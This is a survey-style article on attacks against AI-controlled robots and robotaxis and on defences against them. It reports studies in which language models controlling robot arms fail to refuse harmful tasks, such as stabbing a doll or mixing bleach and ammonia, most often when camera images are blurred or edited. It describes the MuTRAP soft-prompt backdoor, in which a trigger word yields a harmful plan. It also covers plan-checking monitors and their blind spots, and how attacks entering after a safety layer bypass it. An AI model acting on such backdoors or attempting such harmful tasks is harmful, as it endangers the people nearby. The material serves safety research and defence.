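By 2026, an attacker often did not need to rewrite a dangerous request. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on five dangerous tasks, such as putting a lithium power bank in water or pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup. The models refused 73% of requests for written instructions, but 19% when they controlled a simulated robot by choosing gripper positions. On a real two-armed robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every written request but none of its trials on the real robot.

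Only some of these failures came from not recognising an object. With the objects listed by name, models that answered only in text refused to put the power bank in water in 68 of 70 trials, while models controlling the simulated robot never refused. On the real robot, Claude Fable 5.1 read both chemical labels in 21 of 22 trials that used gripper positions, and attempted to pour in 18 of those 21. Only 12 of the models' 214 refusals came partway through a task.

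### Blurred and edited images

Robocurve, a US company that evaluates robots and employs several of that study's authors, then tested whether altered images make refusal even rarer. Arab 48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026) describes the experiment, which used two models from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google. Each model controlled two robot arms with three low-resolution cameras. The models used their highest reasoning settings and were told not to do harm. The five tasks included stabbing a baby doll, pouring water into a toaster and serving a drink that was really bleach. Each model attempted each task 12 times with original images, 12 with blurred ones and 12 with edited ones, for 900 trials in all.

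ASCII's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) gives the number of dangerous attempts.

| Images | Attempts in 300 trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81 | 27% |
| Blurred | 263 | 88% |
| Edited to hide the hazard | 291 | 97% |

The 97% figure includes cases where the model couldn't see the hazard as well as cases where it saw the hazard and failed to refuse, and the trials can't separate the two. The edits made the doll look like an apple, the toaster like a pot, and the chemical labels like labels for ordinary drinks. If a model tries to stab what appears on its camera as an apple, it hasn't failed to refuse, because nothing in the image gives it a reason to.

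Blurring also hides some of the hazard, but the blur is a visible sign that the image is unreliable. A careful person would not stab an object too blurred to identify. The 88% is therefore better evidence of poor judgment than the 97%, and the 27% is the clearest measure of failed refusal. This rate is much lower than the one in the study by Sun and colleagues, perhaps because of the safety instructions, though the tasks and models also differed.

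The researchers altered the images in software and gave the dangerous instructions themselves. A real attacker would need access to the camera feed, and someone with that access might be able to command the motors directly. But some of the same effects need no computer access. Grease on a lens blurs the image, and a false label on a bottle of bleach hides the danger, although it would fool a human helper too. An owner who meant no harm could then give the dangerous instruction.

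Poor images make robots clumsier as well as less cautious. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) tested four models on harmless tasks with lost frames, covered lenses and image noise. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 5.5's score fell by 0.20 and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell by 0.77. So when blurred images lead robots to attempt a dangerous task more often, the robots may not succeed much more often.

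Vision-language-action (VLA) models, which output movements directly, are also vulnerable to altered images. *PASA-KV* (2026) added a small patch to the camera feed of a real robot arm run by such a model. In the strongest version of the attack, the arm failed all ten trials of each of three tasks, such as putting a pen in a cup. The attack required a digital overlay, and it demonstrated sabotage rather than injury. *Annie* (2025) warns that altered sensor data can also lead a VLA model to make unsafe movements.

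### A tampered model

The third route requires access to the model before the robot is put to use. In *MuTRAP* (2025), Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues attacked a common arrangement in which robots share a large language model on a central server. Each robot adds a soft prompt, a small block of learned numbers that adapts the general model to that robot's job. The attacker can't change the robot or the central model, but either supplies the training data for the soft prompt or does the training.

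The attacker pairs a trigger word with a harmful plan in about a tenth of the training examples. The robot behaves normally until the word appears in a request. Across seven language models, the triggers produced the harmful plan at least 97% of the time. Requests without a trigger almost never did, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the tampering. When 20 triggers were planted at once, each worked at least 98% of the time.

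The team demonstrated the attack on a real arm mounted on a wheeled base. 24 Kanal's *Инженеры смогли обмануть робота так, чтобы тот отрезал пальцы пользователя* describes a request that asked the robot to bring an apple to a chopping board and slice it, and that ended with the trigger. The robot placed the apple on the board, picked up a plastic knife and aimed it at a plastic hand. The demonstration shows that a robot can carry out the plan, but not that it could catch a person who moved away.

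Getting into the supply chain is probably much harder than putting up a sign, but one success could affect every robot that uses the tampered soft prompt. After that, whoever sets off the attack needs only the trigger word and a way to add it to a request, so an expert could do the difficult part months before someone with no technical skill causes the harm. The trigger can also be a physical pattern, as in TrojanRobot, a backdoor that Samarakoon and colleagues cite.

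### Checking the plan

Defenders can inspect a written plan before the robot moves. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to judge the plan. PROTEA removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, then checks the plan one step at a time while tracking what has changed. For instance, throwing away a cardboard box is harmless unless the robot put someone's medicine in it a few steps earlier.

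The researchers tested six judges on household plans, some with harmful steps hidden among harmless ones. Given the whole plan at once, the best judge, Grok-3-mini, caught 95.5% of the harmful plans, and 92.9% of the plans it flagged were harmful. The weakest caught only 50.7%. Checking plans step by step helped the weaker judges but made the stronger ones flag too many harmless plans. Grok-3-mini still caught 94.6% of the harmful plans, but only 68.9% of the plans it flagged were harmful.

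False alarms would be a bigger problem in a home, where nearly all plans are harmless. If half the test plans were harmful, Grok-3-mini wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones when it checked each plan as a whole and 43% when it checked step by step. At those rates, a robot making 50 plans a day would trigger about 4 or 21 false alarms. Owners might well switch off a checker that interrupted them so often.

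PROTEA would probably catch a plan that explicitly includes cutting a hand, although none of the six categories of harm in its tests involves attacking a person. It is less likely to catch a deception in the images. If the robot's description of the room lists a bottle of bleach as juice, a plan to pour a drink will look harmless to the judge. When a VLA model controls the robot, PROTEA has no plan to check.

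### Skill and harm

General-purpose models make the harm from an attack depend less on the attacker's skill, most clearly for slow hazards such as fire, poisoning and toxic gas. An attacker can name a result and leave the movements to the robot, without having to learn the machine's control messages as the Jeep attackers did. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a real robot arm and completed all five harmful tasks it was given, with one trial each. It damaged a computer memory module with water and drew a Nazi flag on a whiteboard, so the possible harm extends well beyond injury.

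The hazards in a room can also matter more than the robot's strength. An arm that moves slowly and stays within the force limits for collaborative robots can still mix bleach with ammonia or leave a pressurised can on a burner. Either action could injure people outside the arm's reach.

Direct attacks on people are harder because these robots are slow. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports on an earlier version of the tests by Sun and colleagues, in which GPT-6 Astra took a median of 107 seconds on the doll task. An alert adult could walk away in that time, but an infant could not. Many attempts also failed. Astra completed 60 of the 97 harmful tasks it attempted, and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80. Overheating arms ended 25 of the 300 trials. But the arms cost only $2,999 each, so price would not stop many attackers from practising.

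All these tests used laboratory robots or simulations, and newer models may refuse more often. *Refusals That Bend* (2026) found that one version of Google's Gemini Robotics planner refused 64.9% of a set of tasks and its successor refused 78.3%. The successor was also harder to talk out of its refusals.

Other protections don't depend on the model's judgment. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter and for a physical emergency brake. *X-Safe* (2026) tested a related safeguard that blocks unsafe movements. The tests used two types of arm and included a human operator trying to cause trouble. Such a system can keep an arm away from someone's face no matter who controls the arm, but it can't distinguish bleach from water. A plan checker might recognise the bleach, so the two methods complement each other.

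A language model's response time limits which tasks designers can safely give it in a car. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres for every second the model takes to respond, which gives engineers a practical reason to leave emergency braking to faster, separate software. A printed roadside sign might then send the car down the wrong street, but the car could still brake for a pedestrian. If the model can override that software, such a sign could cause a collision at full speed.

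## Stopped robotaxis and the limits of a safe stop

In July 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. This took no computing skill, nor even the careful wording that a roadside sign needs to mislead a language model.

### Cones, ride requests and eggs

The protesters, Safe Street Rebel, opposed a plan to let the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise expand in the city. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes two people running up to a car, setting a cone on it and leaving. The car flashed its lights and would normally stay put until someone removed the cone. A reporter from Mission Local watched the group stop three cars in one evening, two of them in the middle of a street. On its most active night that week, the group stopped about ten. Company staff sometimes arrived within 10 minutes. The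 group tried to avoid junctions, bus stops and occupied cars, but once failed to see a passenger behind dark windows. Neither outlet reports any injuries from the cones.

In July 2025, the software engineer Riley Walz gathered 50 people on a dead-end street, where they all ordered a Waymo at the same time. *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo responded by disabling rides there until the next morning. Nobody got in, and each person paid a $5 no-show fee, or $250 in all, according to SFist's *50 Waymos sent to dead end SF street in pranksters DDoS attack* (2025). The group used Waymo's ordinary app and did not need a software flaw.

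Waymo began service in Denver in September 2026 and soon attributed about 30 incidents to one man. He stopped his car in front of a Waymo, put cones around it and threw eggs. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* reports that prosecutors declined to charge him because they saw no damage, and puts Waymo's costs at about $2,000 so far. Cuthbertson's *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* gives a cost of $800 to $2,000 per vehicle. One passenger felt "more shocked than scared", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*.

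Other passengers have been in more danger. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a man in San Francisco who kept a Waymo from moving for six minutes while he punched its windows and screamed at the three people inside. Waymo's support staff told them to stay in the car and did not drive it away remotely. The car drove off by itself when the man stepped back. Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026) reports that in May 2026 two vandals shattered the windscreen of another stationary Waymo with a passenger in the front seat. He was trapped for about 10 minutes. A safety analyst would probably rate a gentle stop on a city street S0 because the stop itself injures nobody, but the scale leaves out what someone outside can do to the people in a stopped car.

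### Why an unexpected input becomes a stop

A Level 4 car has no driver to take over, so it needs a fallback manoeuvre for situations it can't handle. Engineers call the state the car ends up in a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name is misleading, because the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even though another action might be safer.

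Stopping is usually a sensible default because it removes the car's kinetic energy and gives remote staff time to look at the situation. A car also can't easily distinguish a protester's cone from a road worker's, and ignoring the road worker's cone could kill someone. Designers therefore accept many needless stops to avoid one missed hazard. Ziwen Wan, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, told NPR, in a story republished by KQED, that ordinary objects could make open-source driving software halt for this reason. Wan did not study Waymo's or Cruise's software. Waymo said that the protesters had misunderstood how its cars work.

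If an input reliably makes a car stop, anyone who can produce it can easily disrupt the service, but they do not gain control over where the car goes next. Designing cars to stop this way therefore makes interference easier but usually makes its consequences milder, as long as the car stops somewhere safe.

### Stops in traffic

Several non-malicious events show that a stopped robotaxi can still put people at risk. In one, on the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports that some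 passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. Police recorded no injuries, but ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports several rear-end collisions.

The ifeng article attributes the stoppage to lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered the cars' minimal-risk response. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Baidu had still not published the cause by September. If ifeng's explanation is right, an attacker who could cut that connection might stop a whole fleet without hacking any of the cars. A draft Chinese national standard would require cars to handle lost communications on their own. Cars would then no longer depend on remote help, but they would still need somewhere safe to stop.

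Waymo's cars have also stopped in large numbers without any attack. They blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025, and Waymo paused its service, according to the Associated Press' *Lyft and Uber drivers protest Waymo robotaxis as California considers further regulations* (2026). On 4 July 2026, Waymos stopped in travel lanes among the holiday crowds. Some had run out of charge, according to Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026).

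A stopped car can also cause harm by delaying an ambulance or fire engine. San Francisco's police and fire departments counted 55 times in six months that self-driving cars interfered with rescue operations. Some cars blocked fire station driveways or did not move for first responders. These incidents were not malicious, but someone could deliberately use a cone to stop a car in front of a fire station.

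California's 2026 rules require companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* adds that officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. The rules should help clear blocked roads, but companies will need to verify who sent each order, since a forged one could disrupt many cars at once.

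### The Cruise pull-over

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. This was an accident, not an attack. In Koopman's reconstruction, the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped within 1.8 seconds. About a twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving again.

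The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. It relied on tracking data from just before the collision, when the car partly blocked its LiDAR's view of the pedestrian. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them. The car stopped because her body made a wheel spin, and the software detected that the car wasn't moving properly. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

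At 7.7 mph, the car had about a sixth of the kinetic energy it had on impact. But its motor kept pushing, so its kinetic energy at any one moment is a poor measure of the harm. The same is true of a robot joint that crushes a finger.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay still after a crash like this one, according to NHTSA's *Investigation* (2025). California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks after the crash. In the suspension order, the state accused Cruise of not telling it about the dragging, according to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) released.

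The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, but the cars on Wuhan's ring road would have been safer at the roadside, so no fixed fallback suits both cases. A car needs accurate information about its surroundings to choose between stopping in place and pulling over, and it may have started the fallback because it no longer had that information.

### A simple controller that can override a complex one

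Feng and colleagues recommend safeguards that check commands while a machine is running and block unsafe ones. An established way to do this is the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can verify thoroughly. The complex controller drives as long as the simple one could still bring the car to safety. A monitor switches to the simple controller just before that stops being possible.

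For a stationary obstacle straight ahead, the monitor could switch when

d ≤ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² ÷ 2b

Here *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* is the car's speed and *T* is the time before the simple controller's brakes take effect. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the complex controller accelerates at its maximum rate, *a*, throughout that time. The last term is the distance the car then needs to stop if it brakes at *b*.

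Suppose *T* is 0.3 seconds, *a* is 3 metres per second squared and *b* is 8 metres per second squared. The monitor then switches when the obstacle is 18 metres away at 50 km/h, or 6 metres away at 25 km/h. It should return control only at a somewhat larger distance than the one at which it switched, or the two controllers could alternate rapidly.

The rule works the same way no matter why the complex controller failed to brake, whether the cause was a software bug, a hijacked planner or a language model that obeyed a roadside sign. But the check has to come after every other source of commands. An attacker who can send messages directly to the brakes, as in the Jeep attack, bypasses it unless a gateway or similar safeguard protects that part of the network.

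Separate automatic emergency braking is a more limited version. It has one job and ideally its own sensor, because *d* is a measurement. If both controllers use the same LiDAR and an attacker hides a pedestrian from it, the monitor detects no obstacle and never switches. Even a carefully verified simple controller will then fail along with the complex one.

If the simple controller has its own radar, an attacker has to hide the pedestrian from both sensors. But a phantom object in either sensor's data can now stop the car, so the extra protection against collisions makes the car easier to disrupt. Sensor fusion that accepts a detection from either sensor has the same tradeoff.

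The Cruise crash shows why the source of a safety check's data matters. The check that ran after the collision used data from the same obstructed view and reached the wrong conclusion. A separate measurement, wheel slip, did trigger a stop, but only after the car had dragged the pedestrian for several seconds.

The switching rule also assumes that braking is safe. It is based only on what is ahead, so on a motorway it could prevent a collision ahead but cause one from behind.

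### Lower speeds and smaller areas

A speed cap limits harm even when every check fails, and a restricted operating area can do the same by keeping cars off fast roads. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three cars had entered a construction zone on 5 November and another had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles the next day. Neither incident was malicious, and Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

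California's freeway ban will remain until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problems, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo's earlier attempt to fix them was not enough. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company suspended freeway trips in May, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed the trips in July. After the November ban, it also paused freeway trips in its other markets.

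Waymo's cars still run on ordinary streets. A car travelling at 35 mph has 71% less kinetic energy than the same car at 65 mph, so the ban greatly reduces how badly most crashes could injure someone. It also removes the danger of a sudden stop in freeway traffic. But the ban doesn't make an attack harder, because the cars have the same sensors, radio links and ride-booking app as before. People on foot may even find the cars easier to reach on streets than on freeways, where they couldn't put a cone on a car passing at 65 mph.

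The car's software has to enforce these limits, so they are more dependable against accidents and misleading signs than against someone who has taken over that software. They can also leave a car with no permitted route. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) describes a non-malicious incident in April 2024, when six Waymos got stuck at a closed road beside a freeway ramp. The first one's only other route was the freeway, which Waymo at the time used only with a human driver. Clearing all the lanes took up to 30 minutes.

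### Slowing or steering instead of stopping

A car could also respond to a suspected attack in proportion to the danger. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, present such a system, called RAIL. It monitors three warning signs, each scored from 0 to 1: whether the car is turning differently from its plan, how soon it could hit something, and whether its LiDAR readings look abnormal. RAIL combines them as

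risk = 1 − (1 − 0.3 × turning) × (1 − 0.4 × collision) × (1 − 0.3 × LiDAR)

If the risk exceeds 0.3, RAIL chooses a protective response, such as correcting the steering, braking or capping the speed. It then blends that response with the original command, giving the response more weight as the risk rises. Given how RAIL weights the three risk scores, a maximum collision score can trigger a response by itself, but a maximum turning or LiDAR score can't, because alone it brings the risk to exactly 0.3.

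The researchers tested RAIL in the MetaDrive driving simulator. Each attack lasted 5 seconds and recurred every 30 seconds. One attack altered the steering or acceleration command by up to half its full range, and the other added a phantom obstacle 4 metres ahead to the LiDAR data. HACO and HAIM are earlier systems that learn from human interventions, and PPO is a standard learning method.

| System | Crashed or left the road, altered commands | Human took over, altered commands | Crashed or left the road, phantom | Human took over, phantom |
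|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 62% | 85% | 23% | 21% |
| HACO | 75% | 90% | 29% | 24% |
| HAIM | 65% | 74% | 20% | 17% |
| RAIL | 34% | 37% | 11% | 3% |

RAIL roughly halved the rate of crashes and road departures compared with HAIM, the best of the earlier systems against phantoms. For every system, altered commands did more damage than phantoms, although altering commands requires much deeper access. This fits the idea that harm rises as an attack enters closer to the actuators. But the measure is biased toward that result, because a phantom mainly causes needless braking, which is counted only if the car then crashes or leaves the road.

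The test also favoured RAIL because the false commands entered before its safety layer, where RAIL could correct them. An attacker who entered after that layer would bypass it. A human driver took over in 37% of the runs with altered commands, but a robotaxi has no driver to do so.

The exact rates also call for caution. HACO reached its destination without crashing or leaving the road in 58% of runs with altered commands, but the table lists a 75% rate of crashing or leaving the road. These add up to more than 100%, so they may come from different sets of runs. Even without an attack, RAIL averaged 0.75 collisions or lane departures per run, compared with 0.03 for a human expert, so its driving is far from ready for real roads.

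A protective system can easily become too cautious. In another test, Wasif and colleagues trained RAIL without the penalty for intervening. Its average speed in normal driving fell from 22.8 to 16.6 km/h, and it completed 74% of its trips instead of 85%.

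## The automotive standard: rating feasibility and impact

Carmakers can't defend equally well against every poster, laser and radio attack, so they rank them by risk while designing a car. The usual procedure comes from ISO/SAE 21434 (ISO/SAE, 2021), which covers the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles but not robots.

UN Regulation No. 155 gives this ranking legal weight by requiring a cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment of the vehicle for type approval. Type approval is the official permission to sell a model. Manufacturers must renew the management system's certificate every three years, according to *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* by Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025). An annex to the regulation lists threats that the assessment must consider. Breier and Hou note that these include hardware tampering and debug ports left over from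 development, so manufacturers can't ignore attacks that require physical access to the car.

Manufacturers can use the standard to show that they meet the regulation. In slides from March 2021, Mackay (2021) of General Motors called the standard "a safe attestation option" and noted that a draft guide matched the regulation's requirements to the standard.

### From asset to risk value

In the standard's procedure, called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), analysts first describe the system, its boundary and its connections. They then list the assets, which are the things worth protecting, and the property of each that an attacker could violate. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) gives the example of data sent to the brakes, whose integrity matters because a false message could stop the car.

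The damage scenario describes the result for road users. In the braking example, the car brakes fully for no reason at high speed and collides with another vehicle. The threat scenario describes the cause, in this case forged messages sent to the brake control unit. An attack path lists the steps from an entry point to the asset, such as from the cellular link through the entertainment unit to the brakes. One threat scenario can have several attack paths.

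Analysts rate the impact of each damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe, separately for safety, finances, operation and privacy. The safety rating follows the severity classes of ISO 26262, from negligible for S0 to severe for S3, so a collision likely to kill someone is rated severe. Analysts also rate the feasibility of each attack path, from very low to high. If several paths lead to the same threat, analysts can use the rating of the easiest one, as in the standard's example.

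A matrix combines the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. The matrix below is the standard's example, and companies can use their own.

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The company then decides whether to avoid the risk by removing its source, reduce it with a security measure, share it with another party or accept it. In Breier and Hou's experience, companies commonly reduce risks with a value of 3 or more. At that threshold, a company would leave a potentially fatal attack unaddressed only if it rated the attack's feasibility as very low.

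### Three ways to rate feasibility

The standard gives three example methods for rating feasibility. The simplest, the attack-vector method, bases the rating only on the class of access an attack requires. Feasibility is high for network access, medium for adjacent, low for local and very low for physical.

The CVSS method calculates how easily someone can exploit a flaw:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

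V depends on the access class, C on the complexity of the attack, P on the privileges the attacker needs and U on whether a user has to do something. Each number is larger when the attack is easier. A result of 1.05 or less means very low feasibility. For physical access V is 0.20, so even the simplest attack reaches only

8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.91.

Every physical attack therefore gets a very low feasibility rating under this method too. The highest possible scores for the other classes are 2.52 for local access, 2.84 for adjacent and 3.89 for network.

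The attack-potential method adds up points for five kinds of effort. Breier and Hou give the standard's example values as follows.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
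| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. An attack that takes more than a month can't be rated high, because the 17 points for time alone exceed 13. EVITA, an older method that influenced the standard, gives only 10 points for the same period.

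### A poster and a cellular exploit

The scores below are hypothetical and don't come from the standard or a published assessment. The poster copies a published design that makes a car misread the road. The exploit is a new way into a car over the phone network that takes one expert several months to develop, somewhat like the Jeep takeover. Both could cause a fatal crash, so the impact is severe.

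| | Copied poster | New cellular exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a week: 1 | Up to six months: 17 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 5 | 24 |
| Feasibility by attack potential | High | Low |
| Risk value by attack potential | 5 | 3 |
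| Feasibility by attack vector | Very low | High |
| Risk value by attack vector | 2 | 5 |

If the analyst puts the poster in the physical class of the attack-vector method, the two methods rank the attacks in opposite order. A company that acts on risk values of 3 or more would ignore the poster under the attack-vector method. Under the attack-potential method, it would treat both attacks and start with the poster. Even if the poster could cause only major harm, its risk value would be 4, compared with 3 for the exploit.

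The comparison is a little unfair because it compares a copied poster with an original exploit. If an expert took a month to design the poster from scratch, the attack would score 11, and its feasibility would still be high. If the design took two months, it would score 24, the same as the exploit. Once someone publishes the exploit, a proficient attacker might repeat it within a week, which would score 5. The attack-vector ratings would stay the same in all these cases, so they can't reflect how publication makes an attack easier.

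Neither method has a separate term for how often an attack works. Most of the hiding patches in the tests on production cars failed. An analyst can account for that failure rate only indirectly, for instance by adding the time needed to find a patch that works.

### Cybersecurity assurance levels

The standard also has an optional scale, the cybersecurity assurance level (CAL), for how thoroughly engineers should design and test a component's security. It runs from CAL1, the most basic, to CAL4. An example in the standard sets the level from the impact and the attack vector. For attacks that need physical access, the level is CAL1 if the impact is moderate or major and CAL2 if it is severe, which are the lowest levels in the example for each degree of impact.

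This table bases the assurance level on access and severity, not on how much work the attack takes. The poster would get CAL2, while the cellular exploit would get a higher level even though it took months of work. This approach is practical because engineers can usually tell from an early design which parts connect to a network, long before they can estimate how hard those parts are to break into. But the table requires the least assurance for attacks that someone can carry out beside the car.

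Breier and Hou propose a different criterion for attacks on hardware. They ask whether a successful attack would affect more than the attacked unit, for instance by revealing a key that many cars share, or would defeat a safeguard that other safeguards depend on, such as the check on new software. If either is true and the impact is major or severe, they require test results before an analyst assumes the hardware resists the attack.

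Papers from October and November 2026 still use the 2021 edition of ISO/SAE 21434. A companion specification, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, was being published in October, according to Breier and Hou. It develops the assurance levels further and adds targeted attack feasibility, the rating a design should achieve once its defences are in place. For example, a manufacturer could require that the feasibility of an attack on the steering be rated low or lower.

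Few suppliers seem to use the assurance levels so far. Simon and colleagues list 20 operating systems and related products for vehicles, of which 14 hold the top ISO 26262 safety rating. Only five have a cybersecurity assurance level, and only one of those, Green Hills' INTEGRITY, has CAL4.

### Attacks made in person

Breier and Hou tested the example methods on a hypothetical but typical gateway design with seven attack paths that required physical access. Every path had a risk value of 1 or 2 under both the attack-vector and CVSS methods. One path used an open debug port to read a secret shared by every car of that type. A company with a risk threshold of 3 would not have had to close the port. Under Breier and Hou's own rules, five of the seven paths had a value of 4 or 5.

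They also looked at ten published attacks on real automotive parts, all of which involved physical access and would therefore be rated very low for feasibility. In two of them, researchers extracted a master key from equipment in their possession. They could then copy a car's remote control after eavesdropping on one or two of its radio signals. The laboratory work required physical access, but the later attack on a stranger's car did not, so rating the whole path as physical would hide its most dangerous part.

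The number of cars an attack can reach is part of its impact, and the type of access it requires is a poor substitute for that number. Remote attacks can reach many cars at once, which is a good reason to worry about cellular links and could be used to defend the priority that the attack-vector method gives them. EVITA counts vehicles under severity instead, with a rating of 3 for fatal injuries in one vehicle and 4 for fatal injuries in several. Counting them this way would raise the risk rating of a stolen master key as well as that of a worm, and could also cover a poster that misleads every car that passes.

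The attack-potential method avoids the automatic very low rating, but Breier and Hou do not extend their additional rules to posters or lasers. They say sensor spoofing needs its own interpretation of feasibility.

### How much depends on the analyst

The attack-potential method can give the same attack any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on the attacker's circumstances. Breier and Hou show this with an electromagnetic pulse that makes a chip accept unauthorised software. Developing the attack for the first time scores 27 points, which is very low feasibility. Repeating it on one's own car scores 11, which is high. The attack scores 15, or medium, for a mechanic with temporary access to the car, and 21, or low, for a stranger who has to remove and replace the unit unnoticed. If the impact is major, the risk values for these four cases range from 1 to 4.

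The owner has an easier task than the stranger, so this spread doesn't mean the method is arbitrary. It does make a rating hard to interpret unless the analyst specifies the attacker. Even then, analysts can disagree. Breier and Hou cite an industry complaint that analysts understand the window of opportunity very differently.

The scoring formula may matter less than these judgments. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting compared attack potential with the scale from HEAVENS, another automotive method, in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*. HEAVENS uses the same factors except elapsed time. The two scales gave the same rating for 189 of the 256 possible combinations of the four shared factors, and never differed by more than one level.

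But the comparison lacked a value for elapsed time, so the researchers set it to half the total of the other four factors. For the cellular exploit in the example, this would give 3.5 points for time instead of 17 and change its feasibility from low to high. The close agreement therefore results partly from this assumption, and it is weak evidence about attacks that take unusually long but require little else. Röttgermann and colleagues expect the attack-vector and CVSS methods to differ more from attack potential.

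Software can make part of the process more consistent. *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (Ebrahimi, Striessnig et al., 2022) describes a way to generate attack paths from a model of the car's design, so different analysts can start from the same list. Someone still has to supply the rules and judge how much effort each attack would take.

TARA 2.0, the method proposed by Benyahya, Collen and colleagues, attaches an objectivity score to each assessment. The experts rate their certainty, peer review, use of measurable tools and impartiality from 0 to 1, and the score is the average of the four ratings. In the demonstration, impartiality was only 0.5 because the experts came from vehicle manufacturers. Readers can use the score to spot possible bias, but it doesn't correct the assessment, and because the experts rate themselves, overconfident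 experts may get higher scores.

Evidence is a better remedy where it exists. Breier and Hou give a chip no credit for resisting an attack until someone has evaluated that resistance. In one of their examples, the theft of a key from a car's security chip has a risk value of 5 under this rule, and a suitable evaluation by the supplier lowers it to 2.

### Secret knowledge and detection

Researchers can also make an attack more feasible by removing its need for secret information. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) simulated an attacker who falsifies a car's lane position on its internal network. One version of the attack required confidential details of the car's control system and scored 21 points, which is low feasibility. The other learned the car's normal behaviour from recorded network traffic and scored 8 points, which is high feasibility.

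Both versions moved the simulated car about 1.25 metres from its intended path, far enough to leave the lane. The possible harm was the same, but the risk value rose from 3 to 5. Both ratings assume the attacker has already reached the network and can replace the lane-position signal, which may be the hardest part of a real attack.

The study also criticises the standard for leaving out detection. Five learning-based intrusion detectors and two simpler monitors raised alarms on at most 2.4% of the data during the new attack. At least one of them flagged the other attack, which used random false positions, almost every time. Yet both attacks had a risk value of 5, because the standard's rating depends only on effort and impact.

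ud din and Ahmed therefore modify an alternative formula from the standard:

risk = 1 + impact × feasibility × evasion

Severe impact and high feasibility each count as 2, and evasion is the share of the attack that the best detector misses. The new attack evades detection about 98% of the time and has a risk of 4.91, compared with 1.01 for the random positions.

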